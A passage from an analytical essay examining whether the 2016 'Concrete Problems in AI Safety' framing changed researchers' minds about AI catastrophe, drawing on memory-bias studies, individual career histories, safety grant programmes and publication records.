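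The samples probably undercount the framing's successes too. An academic who had worked on image classifiers for years, slowly became alarmed by their strange failures, and never attended an effective altruism event would be unlikely to appear in any of them, even though the accident framing was meant to persuade this sort of person. People who came in through effective altruism are much easier to find through it, and they naturally name its books and organisations.

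### Remembering an old opinion

The other difficulty is memory, which better sampling would not fix. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by the psychologists Goethals and Reckman (1973), who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they invited the students to discuss busing in groups of three who agreed on the issue. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, came with persuasive arguments for the opposite view.

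The arguments made students who had opposed busing much more favourable to it, and turned most of its supporters against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the experimenters had those answers and would check. Students in a control group remembered theirs accurately, but those who had been through the discussion remembered opinions much closer to their new ones. On average, the original supporters recalled having opposed busing, and more firmly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had "provided support for their original position".

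If the accident framing changed a researcher's mind in this way, they would now sincerely say that AI had always seemed dangerous to them and that the 2016 paper gave them some good examples. We would then wrongly count them as someone who was already worried.

Two weeks is a short time, and a teenager's view of busing may be easier to change than a scientist's view of their own field, but similar errors appear over longer periods. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises a study by Markus (1986), who used interviews with parents and their children from 1973 and 1982. Both times, people gave their positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women, and in 1982 they also tried to recall what they had thought in 1973. Their views had been fairly stable, but they remembered them as even more stable. The parents believed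 their views had changed more than their children believed theirs had, although there was no significant difference between the two generations.

Lowenthal and Loewenstein also describe the psychologist Michael Ross's explanation for both errors. In his account, people asked about an old opinion start from what they think now and adjust it according to a theory of how opinions change, rather than retrieving the old opinion from memory. They usually assume that opinions stay the same, so they miss real changes. But many also believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, which leads older people to remember being more progressive in their youth than they were. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* states the general rule similarly: people exaggerate how much their past resembles the present if they expect stability, and how much it differs if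 they think change should have happened.

Safety researchers may be prone to both errors. Rationalists admire people who change their minds in response to an argument, and a former sceptic makes a better recruiter than someone who was always worried. A person who thought in 2014 that an AI catastrophe was possible but remote might later remember dismissing the idea. People also adjust their memories to fit a group they belong to. *Learning from the past?* describes a German study in which people answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and tried to recall their answers at the end of 2022. Vaccinated people overestimated how risky they had originally thought the pandemic was, and unvaccinated people underestimated this. The distortion was largest among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. A researcher who has built a career and a circle of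 friends around preventing catastrophe could easily overestimate their early fears in the same way.

Niemi and colleagues (1980), also summarized by Lowenthal and Loewenstein, used interviews in which the same Americans gave their party allegiance in 1972 and again in 1976. About 22% changed it, and 91% of those who did reported that they had not. Among people who kept the same allegiance, 96% correctly reported no change. At these rates, 220 of 1,000 people would have switched, but only about 20 of them would say so. Of the 780 who had not switched, about 31 would say that they had. So about 51 people would report a change, but only two in five of them would have changed according to their own earlier answers.

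Some of the 31 may really have switched parties and switched back between interviews, and party loyalty is vaguer than a change of research field. Safety researchers could remember their own changes much more accurately. Still, the example shows how faulty memories can hide most of the real converts and also produce many false ones.

People may remember the direction of a change better than where they started. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that participants misremembered how productive they had been but remembered fairly well whether their productivity had gone up or down. In its example, someone who rated their productivity at 8 out of 10 in June later remembers it as a 6, but is still right that it had fallen by a point since March. If memories of fear work the same way, "I became more worried" is a more reliable statement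 from a researcher than "in 2015 I wasn't worried at all". But establishing conversion, in the sense used here, depends on the second kind of statement.

### Remembering the cause

People also have trouble identifying what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people could not find it on their own. When someone was stuck, Maier would casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and the person typically started on the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Before giving this hint, Maier showed some people a useless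 one by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own thinking much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems likely to have had that effect. Researchers who fear superintelligence may therefore give too much credit to the book *Superintelligence* and too little to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because a book about that danger seems a more likely cause of their fear than a paper about problems like a robot knocking over a vase.

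This argument has limits. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to correctly identify the real cause of their views when it is both conspicuous and plausible, and a book that leads a doctoral student to abandon a thesis topic is a very conspicuous influence. Researchers are more likely to have missed the framing's effect where it was small and gradual.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

The best evidence of conversion comes from people who wrote down their doubts while they still had them. Karnofsky first came across the idea of risks from advanced AI in 2007, and found parts of it intriguing and other parts senseless. In 2012 he published a long, sceptical critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued, among other things, that an AI could be a tool rather than an agent. It could work out an answer and show it to a person, as a map program does with a route, without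 acting on it. By May 2016 he took the danger seriously enough to make it a priority for Open Philanthropy.

Four months later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the question that had mattered most to him was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry but didn't bother to argue with people who did. The difference between tools and agents had seemed like a good candidate for such a reason. After getting to know AI and machine learning researchers better, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, he came to think that no academic field was responsible for the question of AI risk and that the experts' lack of concern did not rest on any hidden expertise.

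Karnofsky had known the arguments that AI was dangerous for years before he lost his main reason for ignoring them. He does not describe any argument that convinced him, and even *Superintelligence* appears in his account because of how others reacted to it.

The 2016 paper can't have caused Karnofsky's change of mind, because he had set out his new position a month before it appeared. Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, could still have influenced him, since he had discussed MIRI with them since at least 2013 and relied on them as advisers. He also says that two other views changed along with his views on AI. He came to respect the effective altruism community more, and he became more willing to act on careful reasoning where there was no quick feedback to correct it. He says each of these changes helped drive the others. Even with a written record of his doubts and his careful account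 of how they ended, we can't tell how much each influence contributed.

His case does suggest how the accident framing could have converted someone else. A researcher who dismissed the danger because no serious expert seemed worried about it might have reconsidered on seeing a safety paper by people at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their standing would have been persuasive enough without any mention of extinction. Such a convert would probably remember learning that respectable people worked on safety, but might barely remember the paper's five problems.

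### Researchers who changed direction

Alex Turner has the clearest turning point among Barnett's eleven. In 2016, as a student, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that teaches clear thinking. In 2017, while doing an AI doctorate unrelated to safety, he read *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that AI safety was a big problem. He taught himself a lot of mathematics from MIRI's research guide, and in 2018 he got an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at Berkeley. He then changed his research topic and supervisor.

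Turner was the kind of reader the accident framing was meant for, and the paper had been out for about a year. But he says he was moved by the kind of book the paper was deliberately written not to resemble. At least some people with technical training, then, did not need a version of the argument that left out superintelligence. Turner already liked Yudkowsky's fiction, though, which may have made him more receptive than the students around him.

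*The AI Revolution*, a long article on Wait But Why, convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI would be radically important when he was studying mathematics. He taught himself machine learning, but not safety in particular. He then worked on machine learning at IBM Watson and went to the large AI conferences, where he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and paying no attention to the long-term effects. He left for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Bajgar became worried while doing ordinary machine learning, as would be expected if the engineering framing had changed his mind, but he was alarmed by how little his colleagues thought about the long term. A conference full of talks on accident prevention might have reassured him.

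Ethan Perez comes closest to crediting the engineering. He went into machine learning after 80,000 Hours suggested that research there could do a lot of good, enjoyed his first project, and began a doctorate. During the doctorate he moved towards safety, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei. They proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. This is a version of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, which Christiano and Amodei had also worked on. So a technical proposal did draw a machine learning researcher into safety. But Perez describes a change in what he worked on, and doesn't say whether he came to fear a catastrophe. He had also entered machine learning at the suggestion of an organisation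 that took the danger seriously.

Vael Gates began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley in 2016. An interest in computational models of thought led Gates to CHAI, and through CHAI to effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety. The academic interest came before contact with the worried community, as the conversion story predicts. However, Gates stresses that this path led to social science and community building around the field, not to a career as a safety researcher.

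The best-known changes of mind came later, from people with far more to lose. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping create modern deep learning. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He has traced his alarm to ChatGPT, which made him expect human-level AI much sooner. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Both men attributed the change to what the models could do, much like the Anthropic co-founder who came to take AI more seriously because of arguments about scale.

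| Person | Before | After | Cause the person names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Published a sceptical critique, 2012 | Made AI risk a priority by May 2016 | Contact with AI researchers, the reception of *Superintelligence*, reports from Puerto Rico |
| Turner | AI doctorate unrelated to safety, 2017 | Safety research from 2018 | *Superintelligence* |
| Bajgar | Machine learning at IBM Watson | Joined the Future of Humanity Institute | Conferences that ignored long-term effects |
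| Perez | Machine learning doctorate | Research closer to safety | *AI Safety via Debate* |
| Gates | Neuroscience doctorate from 2016 | Social science and community building around AI safety | Contact with CHAI |
| Bengio | Expected human-level AI much later | Called for a pause, March 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Hinton | Thought it 30 to 50 years away or more | Warned the public, May 2023 | The abilities of recent models |

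None of the seven names the 2016 agenda, and only Perez names anything like it. Karnofsky changed his mind too early for the paper to have influenced him, which leaves six. If one in five people like them would credit the paper, the chance that none of the six does is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If half would, it is under 2%. So even if the six had been drawn at random, which they were not, their accounts would be evidence that people don't usually credit the framing, but would be quite compatible with one in five crediting it.

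### What the dates can rule out

A cause has to come before its effect, so it helps to put the rival explanations in order:

- July 2014: *Superintelligence*
- January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
- mid-2020: GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could take on many new tasks after seeing a few examples
- November 2022: ChatGPT
- March and May 2023: the letter calling for a pause, then a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which Hinton and Bengio both signed

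Karnofsky changed his mind early enough to rule out everything from June 2016 onwards as a cause. Turner changed his early enough to rule out GPT-3 and everything after it, but the book, the conference and the paper remain possible causes. Nearly everything on the list had happened by the time Hinton spoke out. Dates are therefore most informative about the people who changed their minds first, and least informative about the many who began to voice alarm in 2023, when a new model, an open letter and a famous colleague's warning could all come within a few weeks.

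Even when someone becomes worried right after an event, the event may have changed their view only slightly. For example, a researcher might call an AI catastrophe a serious danger once they put its chance at 10%. If they put it at 3% in 2015 and raise their estimate by one percentage point each year as AI improves, they reach 10% in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They will very likely remember ChatGPT as the thing that convinced them, although it contributed one point of the seven-point rise.

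Now suppose the same researcher read the 2016 paper and raised their estimate by two percentage points, because the problems seemed likely to get worse in more capable systems. They would then reach 10% in 2020 instead of 2022, and credit GPT-3. The paper would have made them alarmed two years earlier, though they might never mention it. Without the paper, they would still be worried today. This kind of influence could be common among safety researchers without showing up in their accounts or in the number who are now worried.

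Some of those who spoke up in 2023 may not have changed their minds. Academics who worried about existential risk had reason to keep quiet while most of their colleagues thought the subject fringe. A statement with two Turing Award winners among its signatories made the worry much safer to admit, so we would expect many people to admit it for the first time in 2023 even if nobody's private estimate of the risk had changed. The accident framing could also have made people more willing to speak without changing their views, by making safety an ordinary topic at machine learning conferences.

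Old emails, a friend's notes of conversations at the time, or a job turned down over safety concerns could show that someone was worried but silent. A detailed and candid argument against the danger, like Karnofsky's in 2012, is good evidence that the writer really doubted it. Without either kind of evidence, a researcher who now says "I was always worried, I just couldn't say so" may be remembering accurately, or may be making the same honest mistake as the students who forgot they had ever supported busing.

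## What a researcher's funding reveals

Grant applications can be better evidence of what researchers thought than their memories, because applicants write them before they know how the next decade will turn out. Several funders who fear an AI catastrophe have paid machine learning researchers to work on safety, but accepting the money doesn't show that a researcher shares that fear. The recipient may have been worried already, may have become worried after receiving the grant, or may have borrowed the funder's language to get the money without changing their views.

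These histories would leave different records:

| What happened | Before the grant | During the grant | After the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder picked a worried researcher | Related work or statements of concern | Much the same work, with more money | The same concern |
| The researcher changed their mind | Other topics, with doubt or indifference about catastrophe | New topics and the first statements of concern | Concern that lasts, even in front of audiences that don't reward it |
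| The researcher borrowed the language | Other topics | Old methods under new labels, with concern mostly in proposals and reports | The new vocabulary fades |

During the grant, a researcher who has come to worry about AI risk may look the same as one who has only adopted the language, since both write about risk for the same funder. A researcher who was already worried but had kept quiet could also seem to have changed their mind, if a respectable grant made it easier to speak. Some people keep working on the new problems permanently because they find them interesting, without ever expecting a disaster.

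Scientists in other fields admit to tailoring their proposals. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* quotes one interviewee who said "We played the game" and explained that applicants practically need to have done half the work before they get the money. A proposal written that way reflects the applicant's past work as much as their plans.

### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had just held the Puerto Rico conference. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that Musk was impressed by the many AI researchers who had signed the institute's open letter on keeping AI robust and beneficial. In an overview of AI risks that August, staff at Karnofsky's organisation wrote that they did not know how far the signatories saw themselves as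 supporting research on losing control of advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) warned of catastrophe but invited proposals from researchers who did not share that worry. It said that creating human-level or superhuman AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. But the institute accepted any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than merely more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its current abilities, and an applicant could meet this standard with a near-term problem whose solution looked like a first step. Applicants did not need relevant publications, because the institute wanted to encourage people to enter new areas.

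The call therefore did not use the accident framing, although many of the projects it invited would have fitted the 2016 paper. A grantee who came to fear a catastrophe could have been persuaded by the argument about superhuman AI, which the 2016 paper set aside.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of almost $100 million. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in two rounds. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the $6 million of Musk's money available for the grants. In July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, and planned to give them about $7 million. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists awards totalling $6.5 million.

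Some applicants already belonged to the small community that worried about AI. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that the applicants included one of Open Philanthropy's paid scientific advisers, five people with past or present ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI, which submitted two proposals. Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed they would not have without him. Four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety field.

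The winning projects varied widely, but some of the grants paid people who were already thinking about the long term to continue. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project to forecast when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow, received $49,310. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the project already had $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute.

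Another team wanted to improve software that writes programs from a user's examples. Such software can be truthful without being helpful. If someone asks for a word that starts with "a", for example, it may return just "a". People could work on this problem whatever they thought about human extinction. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, proposed systems that notice when they cannot cope with a new situation. At the time, he spoke of making AI behave "carefully and conservatively" in a world full of things its designers had not anticipated. His concern was close to the problem the 2016 paper calls distributional shift, and it does not show whether he feared a catastrophe.

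### Fellowships and the 2021 call

Open Philanthropy later ran a fellowship for doctoral students. Its staff chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. They looked for strong academic records, technical skill, careful thinking and an interest in putting AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" at the centre of their research. Students who expected AI to bring great prosperity could also meet that last criterion, but it would still have favoured worried students over those who only wanted to build a better image classifier.

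The Open Phil AI Fellowship selected 40 fellows between 2018 and 2022, at a cost of about $8.7 million. It accepted fewer than 3% of applicants in its first four years. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised the programme to a mailing list for women in machine learning and welcomed students who already had funding but liked its "mission and community". These students had less reason to feign interest for money, so the advertisement would have attracted people who were already sincerely interested.

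The topics of the 2018 class suggest that the fellowship also supported researchers who weren't safety specialists. Aditi Raghunathan worked on making machine learning provably reliable against adversaries, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong on what happens inside neural networks. But Noam Brown had built the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison was improving general tools for inference and optimisation. Open Philanthropy gave all the fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. A change of mind would be easiest to detect in someone like Brown or Maddison, whose earlier topics had little to do with accidents, but we would also need to know what they thought about catastrophe when they applied.

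Open Philanthropy was more explicit about its worries in a draft of its next large call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021). Two staff members wrote that the work would go better if researchers "understand our background views about alignment risks". The views they set out included the fear that AI systems more capable than humans would seek power and leave people with little or no influence over the future. Anyone could apply for up to $750,000 over two years. Applicants had to explain how a successful project would help prevent the failures described in the call or otherwise make such a loss of control less likely, and the staff promised to examine these explanations critically.

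Every applicant had to connect the project to the failures in the call or to a loss of control. A sceptic could do this well by explaining how the project would help if the danger were real, so such an explanation in a winning proposal is almost no evidence of what its author believed. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $15,700,072 for projects under this call, including work by academics at Stanford, Toronto and New York University.

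A researcher can take government money without engaging with such views. The US National Science Foundation asked for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, a topic that appeals to engineers for many reasons. Its grantees are a better place to look for converts than Open Philanthropy's, because fewer of them probably applied out of fear. But worried people had some influence on the wording of the foundation's request too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose warnings about advanced AI resemble Bostrom's, pressed the foundation to include language similar to that of the 2015 competition. A programme director had contacted him partly because of the open letter.

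The private funders have since become more open about what they fear. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 programme aimed to keep AI "robust and beneficial", now offers doctoral fellowships in "AI Existential Safety" and publishes a definition of which research qualifies. A student who applies for a fellowship with "existential" in its name has probably thought about extinction already, so concern among recent fellows is even weaker evidence of changed minds than concern among the 2015 grantees.

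### The price of a new topic

If money easily moved scientists from one subject to another, a risk-focused funder could fill a field with people who had no previous interest in it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to change subjects. The US National Institutes of Health lets scientists propose almost any biomedical project in its open competitions, but it also sets money aside for topics it wants covered. Scientists can choose whether to enter these targeted calls.

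Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using software that compares the terms in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones. In his model of the decision to enter, a call is more attractive if it offers more money or has fewer competitors, and less attractive if it is further from the scientist's existing work. Observing who entered which calls let him estimate how much extra money makes up for a given distance.

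Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the paper, in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers illustrates the distances with a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Its possible next projects, which an outsider might call the same subject, include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

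By comparison, the 2015 safety grants were tiny. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change topics as biomedical researchers, grants this small would have led hardly any of them to switch, and most recipients must have already been working on something similar or have relabelled their work.

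But the comparison is rough. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine learning theorist may need little more than time. Doctoral students have hardly any earlier work to abandon. Scientists also stay in their fields for reasons other than money. Myers cites research finding that after a scientist's untimely death, people from neighbouring fields moved into that scientist's area, perhaps because there was less competition or a gatekeeper had gone. In AI safety, fear of looking foolish was part of what kept researchers out, and a small grant that had passed expert review might have reduced that fear more than its size suggests.

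Researchers can make even a large change of topic without changing their beliefs. A virologist who moves from Zika to dengue because a grant is available has not necessarily decided that dengue is the greater threat. Looking for converts only among researchers who changed topics for a grant could also miss some. A computer vision researcher might become convinced that AI could end civilisation but stay in computer vision because they have a laboratory, students and a reputation there.

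### What became of the 2015 grantees

Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed the competition in their *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, after the projects had been running for a year and a half. They judged that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. They thought nine other projects looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

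They had also become somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. They did not say how many grantees they suspected of this, and mostly left projects unnamed to protect reputations. By then, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but we can't tell from those figures whether anyone had come to fear a catastrophe.

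A few individual histories are easier to follow. Russell led one of the winning projects on how machines might learn what people value. In February 2014, more than a year before he won the grant, he had discussed with GiveWell the danger of an AI with a badly chosen goal, so the competition cannot have given him the idea. The grant money also supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a large machine learning conference in 2016. He had already argued tentatively for precautions against global catastrophes in his 2015 essay.

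Fong, from the 2018 fellowship class, also received funding through the 2021 call. By then she was at Princeton, and the award was for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. She had therefore stayed in a field that safety funders supported. But she was already working on interpretability when she became a fellow, so there was no large change of topic to explain, and we can't tell from either award what she thought about catastrophe.

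### Did philanthropists create the field?

Critics of AI safety often point to its funding. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that safety research has neglected harm to Black people, and that the AI safety movement used money and political influence to shift attention from present harms to existential risks. Silva cites Ahmed et al. (2023), who describe safety researchers as a community that grew up mainly outside universities, with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funding networks. Silva also cites Gebru and Torres, who trace the movement's ideas through earlier ideologies to eugenics.

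A stronger version of this criticism would be that philanthropists manufactured the field. Silva does not attribute that claim to Ahmed and co-authors or to Gebru and Torres, but it bears directly on whether researchers changed their minds. If few safety researchers would exist without the money, most of them probably weren't worried before it arrived. Those who now voice fear must then have changed their minds or learned to say what funders want to hear.

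Defenders of the funders can reply that they backed people who were already at work. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were active before 2015, and so were Russell, Christiano and Grace. If this account is complete, most of the worried grantees were worried before they were funded, and few were converted. Anyone who believes the engineering framing changed many minds therefore needs a history closer to the critics', in which people came to safety work without already fearing a catastrophe.

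Open Philanthropy's own review concluded that eight grantees would probably have done similar work without the funding and nine probably would not have, which gives each side some support. The funders also wanted to build a field. GiveWell described the competition as the first set of grants that explicitly aimed to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. However, the funding could have led those nine grantees to take on safety projects without making them worried about AI.

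The field's later growth is harder to credit to these grants. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, which works out to an increase from roughly 35 papers a year to roughly 1,300. The 40 fellows and the recipients of the 2021 call could have written only a fraction of these, though they may have taught or influenced other authors. ChatGPT's release in the middle of this period gave researchers and companies many other reasons to study the safety of language models.

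### Applicants on either side of the line

Rejected applicants could help settle the argument. The Future of Life Institute planned to choose winners by having a panel of scientists rank the final proposals. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should have been very similar, including in how much they feared a catastrophe. If those winners later became much more worried than the applicants who narrowly missed out, the grant would be the likely cause.

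About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to add money. Some might have won anyway if the institute had cut other grants, but most of the eight probably won because of this late donation. Researchers could compare them with the eight applicants who ranked next.

If the funders mainly picked people who were already worried, concern should be about equally common on both sides of the funding cutoff. If the grants changed minds, concern should be more common among the winners and stay that way after August 2018, when the last grants ended. If the winners adopted the language of AI safety without becoming more worried, they should express more concern in their reports to the institute, but not in anonymous surveys or in later work for other funders.

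Eight winners and eight people who narrowly missed out would be too few for a firm answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that four of the winners and two of the others later feared a catastrophe. The winners would be twice as likely to be worried, but if the six worried people had fallen into the two groups at random, the winners would have at least two more of them about 30% of the time.

The funding cutoff may also not have been strict. If a panel member pushes a favourite proposal over it, the funded and rejected groups become less alike, and Amodei's support had already changed who reached the second round. GiveWell worried that rejection might demoralise talented applicants and put them off safety research. That could create a gap between the groups even if the funded applicants' views never changed. Some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere, which would narrow the gap.

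This comparison would require the panel's scores, the names of the rejected applicants, and a record of any other funding they received. GiveWell could not publish the rejected proposals. The institute did collect much of the information needed to establish people's earlier work, since finalists submitted full publication lists, their current and pending funding, and a statement of how the project fitted into their existing research. The full proposals were due in May 2015, more than a year before the 2016 paper, so these files would show who was already working on its problems. They would not show who was already worried, because the form had no question about that.

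Both groups had read the same call, and both could later read the 2016 paper, so comparing them would measure the effect of winning a grant. Testing the effect of the framing would require varying who encountered it, ideally at random.

Open Philanthropy's fellowship would provide a larger sample, since more than 1,100 students applied for the 29 places in its first four classes. In a future programme, an administrator could ask every applicant how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, without showing the answers to the people who choose the fellows. Applicants would have to trust that their answers would be withheld, or they would give whatever answer they thought the funder wanted.

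## What a researcher's first safety papers reveal

The 2015 safety grant competition had fewer than 300 applicants, but almost everyone who does AI research publishes. Because papers are dated, a researcher's publication list shows what they worked on before safety and when they switched. It doesn't reliably show whether they changed their mind, because many researchers who are worried about AI don't say so in their papers.

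### The first-paper test

The test goes through one researcher's career in order:

1. List their papers and forum posts by the date each first became public.
2. Find the earliest one about a safety problem.
3. Note what they had worked on until then.
4. Check whether that item, or anything earlier, treats an AI catastrophe as a real possibility.

Researchers who express worry about AI safety in their early writing count as already worried. Those who express it only later count as converts, and those who never express it count as unworried.

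Every step depends on an assumption, and the first is that each list of papers belongs to the right researcher. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) draws on 7.2 million computer science papers, and a manual check of 100 authors found that its matching of papers to people was 96% accurate. At that rate, about eight of 200 researchers would have a list that included someone else's papers or lacked some of their own.

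Which paper counts as a researcher's first safety paper depends on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted robustness research as safety when they sorted conference papers. Silva classified the robustness of ordinary models separately and reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems. Someone who started with robust image classifiers in 2017 and moved to deceptive language models in 2022 entered the field in 2017 by Roytburg and Miller's definition and in 2022 by Silva's. The later date gives that person five more years to hear about catastrophe before entering the field, so they are more likely to count as already worried.

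Looking at what researchers studied before their first safety papers helps only if the change of topic reflects a new interest, and it may instead reflect a new grant. Doctoral students often have no earlier topic.

Checking whether a first safety paper mentions catastrophe assumes that worried people mention it and that people who mention it are worried. It also assumes that nobody changes their mind between meeting the accident framing and publishing. A student who read the 2016 paper in July, was alarmed by December and mentioned extinction in a first safety paper the following year would count as already worried, although the framing had converted them. The interval can be short. Alex Turner took up safety research the year after he read *Superintelligence*. If his first safety writing mentioned the danger, the test would group him with people who had feared it for a decade.

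### Hendrycks and Christiano

Dan Hendrycks looks like an ideal example of a researcher converted by the accident framing, because his papers dealt with engineering first and catastrophe later. In October 2016, when he was an undergraduate, he and Kevin Gimpel published a simple method for detecting when a neural network is probably wrong or has been given an input unlike its training data. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", then less than four months old, to explain why such errors matter. He then worked on anomaly detection and on image classifiers that can handle blur, noise and snow. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, published the one-sentence statement about extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed.

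But Hendrycks had gone into AI on the advice of someone from the effective altruism community. This makes it likely that he knew the argument for catastrophic risk before he published anything on safety, though it does not prove that he feared a catastrophe in 2016. His early papers give no hint that he knew the argument.

His later work shows how much depends on which parts of a paper the coder reads. The abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* refers to "high-stakes settings" but not to catastrophe. In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for air crashes and the close calls of the Cold War, and they argue from accidents such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. They rate a problem's importance by whether progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes" only in an appendix that advises researchers on choosing problems. The bibliography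 lists work by Bostrom and a research agenda with "Human Existential Safety" in its title. Someone who coded only the abstract would record no concern about catastrophe. A search for the word "catastrophe" would also find the passages on accidents and the Cold War, which are poor evidence of that concern, and only the appendix gives a good reason to record it. The acknowledgements don't settle the question, because they credit both the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for Hendrycks's fellowships.

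Paul Christiano's papers are misleading in a different way. In 2011, as a student, he and his collaborators published a faster method for approximating the maximum flow through a network. A year later he and Scott Aaronson published a scheme for quantum money, banknotes that the laws of physics would protect from counterfeiters. His papers alone would suggest that he was a theoretical computer scientist who took up safety in 2016, when he co-wrote the paper about the cleaning robot.

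Christiano was blogging about AI risk while he published on algorithms, so including his posts would show a much earlier interest. Much of his output is informal writing. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and co-authors, collected papers and posts on alignment and found only six authors with more than 60 items, including Christiano. The test needs forum posts for people like him, but including them also creates a bias. A researcher who blogs has many more chances to reveal a worry than an equally worried colleague who publishes only two conference papers a year.

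### Mentioning a catastrophe without expecting one

The opposite mistake occurs when people write about catastrophe without fearing it. The abstract of *Whose Safety?* contains the phrase "existential risks", but Silva criticizes the field's focus on them, so a search for the phrase would wrongly flag Silva as a believer.

Reading the whole paper would correct that mistake, but sometimes a researcher's doubts are in another document. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor helped write, with many others, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which discusses the possibility of people losing control of AI. That same year, in an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they considered. The two documents are consistent, because a report on what might go wrong can cover dangers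 that some of its authors think remote. But someone who read only the report would probably count Kapoor among the worried researchers.

Most machine learning papers have several authors, so it is often hard to tell who contributed which part. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has four authors and includes a rating scale in its appendix, but one of them could have worked only on the sections on robustness or monitoring and left the appendix to someone else.

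### Why a worried author might write an unworried paper

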